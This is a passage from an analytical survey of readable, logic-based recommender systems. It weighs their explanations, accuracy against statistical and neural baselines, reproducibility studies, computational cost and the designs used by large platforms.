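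Some logical systems could also show why they learned a rule. ABALearn added the exception because the user disliked Velvette, so ARES could print that reason too. ILASP could list which of a person's choices fit a learned preference and which don't. These explanations would be partial, since other rules might have fitted the same examples. For LIA, even a partial explanation would be difficult, because gradient descent adjusts every weight using the data of many users.

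Thresholds and settings are harder to justify. DEGARI's 30% threshold came from trying different values, and no derivation can justify it further. The derivation also omits the designer's choice between the strong and weak senses of fit, even though that choice determines whether the fast-food restaurant appears.

The problem is worse in an opaque model, because nobody can explain why Ana's vector contains −0.4. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer opaque models, but a complete derivation can still leave out something the user needs.

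### Rules that record a correlation

A rule can accurately describe a model and still mislead people about the world. Lipton discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered asthma patients by treating them less aggressively.

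Readable rules can help people catch such mistakes when they already know the subject. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk will immediately suspect a problem, because she has independent knowledge of asthma. An analyst has no comparable way to judge whether watching three particular dramas really reveals a taste for *The Green Mile*. Rules about named properties, such as the odd condition about news articles between 30 and 60 minutes old, are easier to question.

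Correlations can also depend on what else is in the model. Lipton notes that the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age and infancy. Similarly, the weight from A to C in EASE changed sign when only the setting λ changed.

A derivation does support causal claims about the recommender itself. If Ana deletes B from her history, C's score in EASE falls by exactly B's weight, as long as the service doesn't retrain the model. She can use this to change her recommendations, but it isn't evidence that B made her like anything.

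### Thousands of rules

Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, meaning that a person can inspect the whole model and calculate its output. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. ILASP's preferences for cars are within this limit, but a typical EASE score exceeds it.

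The best reply is Lipton's own distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 possible outcomes contains 1,023 questions, but only ten of them apply to any given case. Ana could follow the path to her recommendation without reading the rest of the tree. However, a short calculation is not enough by itself to explain a recommendation, as matrix factorisation shows.

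The reply is less convincing for some of the logical systems. If LIA shows Ana two active rules, she would have to test all the others to confirm that none of them also fired. ARES may accept a sweet ingredient because no exception is on record, and Ana could confirm this only by searching the whole list of exceptions. A computer can do both checks instantly, but Ana then has to trust the program that did them. Still, she can understand the claim "no exception applies", and another program can verify it.

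Giving users access to a recommender's workings doesn't guarantee that they understand it. Li and colleagues note this about interfaces that let people adjust the weights of a hybrid recommender.

### A good reason that was not the model's

Users may not need the recommender's reason. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) measures "user-side faithfulness", or how well an explanation matches the reasons behind people's own preferences. In one test, on a dataset in which consumers reported their reasons, the paper's system, RecPIE, matched those reasons better than the other methods did. The results suggest that training it to write useful explanations improved the match. Such an explanation can be right about Ana's reasons without containing anything true about how the recommender chose the film.

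*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper its author wrote with Guo and Ustun, argues that researchers should design and evaluate explanations for a specific use. If Ana is deciding what to watch tonight, an accurate sentence about the film's plot and cast will probably help her more than a sum of weights. Lipton adds that people may explain their decisions through a different process from the one they used to make them, and that we still learn from these explanations.

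This is a good argument for showing such sentences, but not for putting "because" in front of them. A service could print a description of the film and, separately, the reason it is on the list. The difference matters when Ana wants to stop getting similar films. If she tells the service that she dislikes the lead actor, but the recommender has no information about actors, her recommendations will not change.

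Judging explanations only by how well people receive them is also risky. Lipton warns that developers who optimise for approval may end up with plausible but misleading explanations, and compares this to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" to disguise discrimination. Automatic scores can have a similar effect because, according to *FIRE*, common measures reward generated explanations for sharing words with a reference text, even if the explanations don't reflect the model's reasoning.

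### What logic adds to a simple model

Many of the advantages that researchers claim for logic don't require it. Consider a linear model with three named features:

| Feature of the film | Contribution |
|---|---|
| It is a thriller | +0.5 |
| It has an actor Ana likes | +0.3 |
| It is over three hours long | −0.6 |
| Score | +0.2 |

Ana can recompute this score from its explanation, which is faithful because it shows the whole calculation and readable because it has few terms, with clear and accurate names. EASE explains its scores completely without logical rules, while ARES uses formal logic but explains only part of its ranking.

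Logic does have an advantage when users want to dispute a recommendation. Lipton argues that a contestable decision needs an explanation made of falsifiable claims, and a way to change the decision if those claims are false. Ana can tell whether "Ana likes thrillers" is false, but while she may feel that the +0.5 is too high, she has no way of knowing the right number.

A strict rule can also guarantee that an item is excluded. RAI's ban on blood excludes every children's programme whose description mentions blood, however well the programme fits otherwise. In the linear model, by contrast, enough positive features can outweigh any fixed penalty. Strict rules can also explain an empty result, as in the survey software shop.

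These advantages weaken once rules have weights. In HyPER and LIA, other rules can outweigh any single one, so a user who reads a rule can't be sure that it will prevail. ARES has no weights in its profile, but its exceptions don't rule out a perfume either. In ILASP, a user can still be sure that a higher-priority preference will prevail over any number of lower ones.

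## What readable rules cost in accuracy and scale

The readable recommenders covered so far range from far less accurate than statistical and neural methods to clearly more accurate. The table lists the main results, worst first. RMSE and MSE (mean squared error) measure error, so lower values are better.

| System | Measure | Readable model | Competitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Recall@5 | .422 | .808 (CoClustering) | 48% worse |
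| Nutrition rules | Share of recommended recipes the user likes | 74% | 85% (neural networks) | 13% worse |
| PSL rules for jokes | MSE | .0535 | .0501 (Bayesian matrix factorisation) | 7% worse |
| Fuzzy rule network, films | NDCG@10 | .233 | .249 (matrix factorisation) | 6% worse |
| HyPER without outside predictors, Yelp | RMSE | 1.195 | 1.179 (average of three methods) | 1% worse |
| LIA, MovieLens 1M | NDCG@20 | .326 | .323 (MultVAE) | 1% better |
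| ILASP, cars | Correct choices between two cars | 88% | 83% (support vector machine) | 6% better |
| Fuzzy rule network, Danish news | NDCG@10 | .566 | .465 (neural news recommender) | 22% better |

The percentages can't be compared across rows, because the measures and the competitors differ. In the joke data, for example, the 7% gap is in squared error and would be about 3% as an RMSE. The two fuzzy networks were tested with all their small weights included, so the short printed rules might do worse. DENOTER and DEGARI are missing because nobody has compared them with another recommender.

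### Where the losses come from

ARES has the largest loss, and Felici and colleagues suspect that it comes from ignoring other users' preferences. Argumentation could use such data. A rule like "If people who like Dream Fragrance also like this perfume, the user will like it" could have exceptions and appear in an argument tree like any other. HyPER has rules of this kind, and its readable version came within 2% of the best statistical result on both Yelp and Last.fm. However, Felici and colleagues did not compare ARES with a statistical recommender that also uses only ingredients, so it is unclear how much of the 48% is due to missing data. They expect ARES to do better with products that have more objective features, such as technology or financial products, but have not tested this.

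The nutrition recommender allows a cleaner comparison because its rules and neural networks worked from the same ingredients, so the loss of 11 percentage points must come mostly from the form of the rules. Each synthetic user's taste was a sum of scores for ingredients, and strict AND and OR rules express sums poorly. Suppose a user likes every recipe that contains at least three of six favourite ingredients. A sum can express this with six equal weights and one threshold, but AND rules need one rule for each possible trio, or 20 in total. For at least five of ten ingredients, they need 252, and the researchers allowed at most 50 per user.

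This is a real limitation of strict logic, and most of the more accurate systems avoid it by adding weights or counts. LIA sums the output weights of its active rules, and ILASP's preferences can count buses or add up walking distances. LIA's rules are still strictly true or false, yet LIA performs about as well as MultVAE. Hard thresholds therefore seem to reduce accuracy very little as long as a step outside the rules can add up their results.

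Keeping explanations short is a different restriction, and it affects statistical models too. A nutrition recommender with thousands of rules per user might match the networks' accuracy, but it would have too many rules for anyone to read. Brevity does not always reduce accuracy much. On Steck's film ratings, SLIM did almost as well as the version of EASE without negative weights, despite having far fewer weights.

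Atoms that people define and name can also leave out useful information. The fuzzy network for news lost its lead on Microsoft's data, which offered fewer features for atoms, though the datasets also differ in other ways. But shared words are atoms that anyone can check, and using them did not reduce accuracy in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026). The paper studied recommendations on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, datasets and small applications. Adding each item's text to EASE improved its recommendations, and the best way to compare texts was to count their words, giving rare words more weight. Vectors from two modern neural language encoders did slightly worse in all four matched comparisons.

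Of the four possible causes, only the difficulty with sums comes from logic itself, and weighted rules largely remove it. Leaving out other users' data is a design choice. Requiring short explanations and named atoms would limit a linear model in the same way.

### Rudin's claim that the trade-off is often absent

Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are generally less accurate. When data are structured and their features are meaningful, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well after careful preparation. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Developers can also use a readable model to find problems in their data and improve the next version.

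Rudin argues more generally that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. This makes it worth searching for a readable model before settling for an opaque one, though the search may fail.

Recommendation only partly meets Rudin's conditions. The arrest data have a handful of informative features, while a user-item table has thousands of columns, each with information about only a few people. EASE performs well on such data, which supports Rudin's argument. But it computes each score as a long sum, so if a readable model must also give short explanations, EASE does not settle whether such a model can be as accurate.

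The nutrition experiment counts against Rudin's claim, since the features were meaningful and the rules still scored 11 points lower. The evidence is weak, though, because the synthetic tastes suited a neural network much better than a short list of rules. Ratings from real people might favour either method. The ILASP results, based on real people's choices between cars and between types of sushi, favour the rules.

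### The baseline problem

All these comparisons depend on how good the competing models were. Beating a badly tuned neural network is weak evidence for a readable model, and if researchers exaggerate what opaque models can do, readable models seem to give up more than they really do.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods such as nearest neighbours often outperformed six of those. A longer follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covered 12 reproducible neural methods published between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods could beat 11 of them, and none of the computationally complex neural methods consistently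 outperformed older techniques such as matrix factorisation or linear models.

The problem has continued with newer kinds of models. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined neural recommenders built to infer what a user is trying to do. The researchers could get the code to run for only five of 13 recent papers in highly ranked outlets, about the same share as in 2019. For each of the five models, at least one traditional method performed better.

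They also found some of the reasons. Two of the original papers fixed the vector length of competing models at 64, in one case "for a fair comparison". The best length differs between models and datasets, so fixing it can put a competitor at a serious disadvantage. In one dataset, interactions from the training data had leaked into the test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so a model could score higher by memorizing them.

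*Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study by Benigni and colleagues of nine diffusion recommenders, which generate recommendations by removing noise step by step. Benigni and colleagues could fully reproduce only a minority of the published results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better. Wang and colleagues have since built shared software for testing 14 diffusion recommenders under the same conditions.

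Podstawski's replication, the most recent of these, covers 38,624 Hugging Face users, 25,080 items and about 1.07 million likes. The table combines some of its results with those of Shehzad and colleagues. It shows Recall@20, except for Hugging Face, where it shows Recall@10. RP3beta simulates a random walk from a user to an item they liked, then to another person who liked it, and on to that person's other items, with a correction for popularity.

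| Dataset | Item neighbours | EASE | RP3beta | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | .156 | .163 | .183 | .173 (DGCF) |
| Yelp | .064 | .064 | .067 | .062 (DGCF) |
| Amazon books, first version | .056 | .071 | .068 | .038 (DGCF) |
| Amazon books, second version | .164 | .161 | .144 | .143 (KGIN) |
| Alibaba fashion | .122 | .120 | .110 | .102 (KGIN) |
| Hugging Face | .141 | .168 | .170 | .162 (KGCL) |

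In every row, the best of the three older methods beats the neural model. Item neighbours win on two datasets, EASE on one and RP3beta on three. Because item neighbours lose to the neural model on Gowalla and Hugging Face, anyone who tests a new recommender should include all three older methods. KGIN's original paper reported .168 on Amazon books, higher than any method in that row, but running the published code gave .143.

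The RP3beta result on Hugging Face is particularly encouraging for short explanations. Like EASE, RP3beta scores items by summing item weights, but in Podstawski's tests it kept at most 200 weights per item, compared with about 25,000 for EASE. RP3beta still found slightly more of the wanted items, though EASE was slightly better on NDCG@10.

Careless testing can also make neural models look worse than they are. In the benchmark's original results on the Hugging Face data, KGIN had a recall of .0096, little better than chance. Podstawski traced this to a reimplementation that did not train part of the model. With the original code and corrected data, KGIN reached .1475. Several other models had stopped training too early. More training raised LightGCN from .130 to .136, still well below EASE.

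These studies weaken the case for accepting an opaque model just because it is supposed to be more accurate. They give less support to rule-based recommenders, because the best-performing methods were linear and nearest-neighbour models, which explain a score by listing items. Logical recommenders have hardly been tested against these models. Pan and colleagues did not compare LIA with nearest-neighbour models or the linear model EASE, and ARES was compared with nearest-neighbour models but not with EASE.

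The replications themselves are narrow in scope. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the papers in the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference. The number of papers grew from two in 2020 to 22 in 2025, but they mostly used the same few datasets, methods and measures as the rest of the field. The success of simple methods on films, books and Yelp reviews may not carry over to a video service with a billion users.

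### Scenarios that double

A recommender also has to produce its results in time. DENOTER and DEGARI depend on T-CL, and Lieto and Pozzato prove that reasoning in T-CL is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

The proof is short:

1. A knowledge base of size n has at most about n typical properties, and each can be in or out of a scenario, so the number of scenarios is at most exponential in n.
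2. Checking one scenario for contradictions takes at most exponential time.
3. An exponential number of exponential checks still takes only exponential time, so T-CL is in the class.
4. T-CL includes an older description logic that is already EXPTIME-complete, so it cannot be easier than that.

Lieto and Pozzato conclude that their approach is "essentially inexpensive" because it stays in the same complexity class as the older logic. It does, but step 3 makes a large practical difference. The older logic might need one check where T-CL needs one for every scenario, and the published algorithm begins by listing all the scenarios. The table shows how the work grows, assuming for illustration that each check takes a thousandth of a second.

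| Typical properties | Scenarios | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |

DENOTER stays near the top of this table because Chiodino and colleagues allow at most five typical properties per genre, and therefore ten per pair. Ten genres form 45 pairs, or 90 if each genre in a pair is used once as the head. That makes at most 92,160 scenarios, which take about a minute and a half to check at the assumed speed. The system does this only once, regardless of the number of viewers. Sorting programmes into the resulting genres then takes little more than comparing words.

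The limit of five properties keeps the system fast but restricts how fully it can describe a genre. With 15 properties for each genre, a single pair of genres would have about a billion scenarios. A program could save time by generating the most probable scenarios first and stopping at the first acceptable one, but it might still have to reject many. In a larger version of the pet fish example, with seven properties and 128 scenarios, the 52 most probable all contain contradictions. Chiodino and colleagues plan to make the program more efficient.

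The number of possible programs also grows quickly when ILASP learns, because any subset of its candidate rules is a possible program. Ten candidate rules give 1,024 programs, and 50 give more than a million billion. ILASP does not try them one by one, but Law and colleagues state that none of the versions they describe copes well with a large number of candidate rules. Later versions did solve other problems, such as learning from many examples or from examples with errors.

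### A million users

ARES has to learn a separate profile for each user, which took 9.16 seconds per user on an ordinary desktop processor. At that rate, one such machine would need about 106 days for a million users. Since no profile depends on another, 106 machines could do the work in about a day. A service with 100 million users would need about 10,600 machines to relearn every profile daily.

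In practice, ARES could relearn only the profiles that have changed, and adding an exception to existing rules is much faster than starting again. The estimate also assumes that profiles stay as small as those in the test, and it excludes the time needed to choose perfumes and generate explanations with a language model.

LIA learns one set of rules for all users and checks them by multiplying matrices. Each training pass over the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M takes 0.75 seconds, so 1,000 passes would take 12.5 minutes. ARES would need more than 15 hours to learn 6,040 user profiles. Part of this difference is due to hardware, since LIA ran on a powerful graphics card, but most of it arises because ARES searches for rules with a logic solver, while LIA adjusts numbers.

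LIA's matrices can also become too large, because they hold two weights for every pairing of a rule with a film. With 2,000 rules and 3,706 films, this makes about 15 million weights. With the same number of rules, a catalogue of a million items would need 4 billion weights, and it would probably need more rules as well. The largest catalogue in LIA's tests had 9,252 items.

EASE scales worse to large catalogues, because its item table grows with the square of the number of items and the time to invert it grows roughly with the cube. Podstawski fitted EASE to 25,080 Hugging Face items in 253 seconds on an eight-core processor, while a single version of LightGCN took about 25 minutes on a graphics card. At a million items, fitting EASE would take about 186 days and its table would need several terabytes of memory. Shehzad and colleagues could not run EASE on one version of the Amazon book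 data because of their hardware, so they took the result from another paper.

Sparse variants of EASE reduce the problem, and neighbour methods avoid the inversion completely. *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026) recommends returning to count-based similarities for this reason, and because they are easier to interpret. EASE fits all its weights together, so it may give rare items poor weights if this improves the overall result, while a count of shared viewers has no such side effects.

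### Writing and maintaining the rules

Computing time often costs less than paying people to write the rules. Law and colleagues point out that non-experts find it hard to write logic programs for real problems, and that the programs need regular revision as circumstances change. They developed ILASP partly to automate this work. ARES and LIA also learn their rules, but someone still has to supply ARES with facts about ingredients and choose the weights in its ranking formula.

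Describing the items can take more work than writing the rules. If a catalogue has 100,000 items, each with five atoms that take half a minute each to check, describing it takes more than 4,000 hours, or over two years for one person. A language model can do much of this work, but its mistakes would appear as facts in derivations.

Errors can also arise when developers combine files that are each correct. The Hugging Face benchmark came with four collections of facts about its items. In three of them, the item IDs did not match those in the file of users' likes, so recommenders attached the facts to the wrong items. One language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, was matched with the only fact about an unrelated application instead of its own 153 facts. The files passed the usual checks, and neural recommenders trained on them without obvious failure. Correcting the IDs raised recall by up to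 73%.

Readable rules would probably have exposed this mistake sooner, though they would not have prevented it. A derivation that recommends a language model because of facts about an unrelated application looks wrong to anyone who knows the site. In a neural model, the only sign of the same error would be somewhat worse recommendations, with no visible cause.

### What descriptions add for new items

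The work of describing items is useful when an item is new and collaborative filtering faces the cold-start problem. Podstawski measured the benefit by hiding all training likes for a set of AI models that developers had derived from older ones. For each user, the recommender had to choose among 354 of these derived models.

| Information used | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | .029 |
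| Which older model each one comes from | .186 |
| Words in the descriptions | .323 |
| Both | .354 |

The second method is close to a rule that anyone can read: if a user likes a model, recommend models derived from it. It performs more than six times as well as chance, although it also uses EASE scores for the older models. Adding the words nearly doubles the result.

Texts and links between items also help with items that have only a few likes. Among items with one to four likes in the training data, EASE placed 0.6% of the wanted ones in the top ten without this extra information and 3.4% with it. For items with at least 100 likes, the extra information made the results very slightly worse. The rarely liked items accounted for only about 5% of the likes in the test data, so a shop with a stable catalogue would gain less from descriptions than one that adds new products every day. Over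 all items, text raised the recall of EASE from .168 to .185.

### What large platforms use

The largest services have moved further from readable models. Meta reported in 2024 that it had deployed generative recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters. These treat a user's history as a sequence and predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. In live tests, they improved the company's metrics by 12.4%. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, reported in 2025 that its generative recommender OneRec was handling a quarter of the requests in its two main apps and had increased the time people spent in them, by 0.54% in one and 1.24% in the other.

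Live tests are more convincing than many academic comparisons because they compare a new model with the company's previous system, which its engineers had good reason to tune. But outsiders can't repeat these tests, and the previous systems were also opaque. The results therefore show that a larger opaque model can beat a smaller one, but they don't measure how much worse a readable model would do. Increasing the time people spend in an app is also a different goal from recommending things they will be glad they watched.

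X, formerly Twitter, published code for its main feed in January 2026. Its engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules. A neural network based on the Grok language model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, repost or block each post. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This last step is easy to follow, but the probabilities come from a network that people can't read, much like the outside predictions in HyPER.

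Rules remain in X's system mainly as filters. Before the network scores any posts, simple conditions remove those that are too old, that the user has already seen, that contain words the user has muted, or that come from accounts the user has blocked. Each condition is a strict rule with readable atoms, and its derivation would fully explain why a post is missing from the feed. The network determines the order of the posts that pass the filters.
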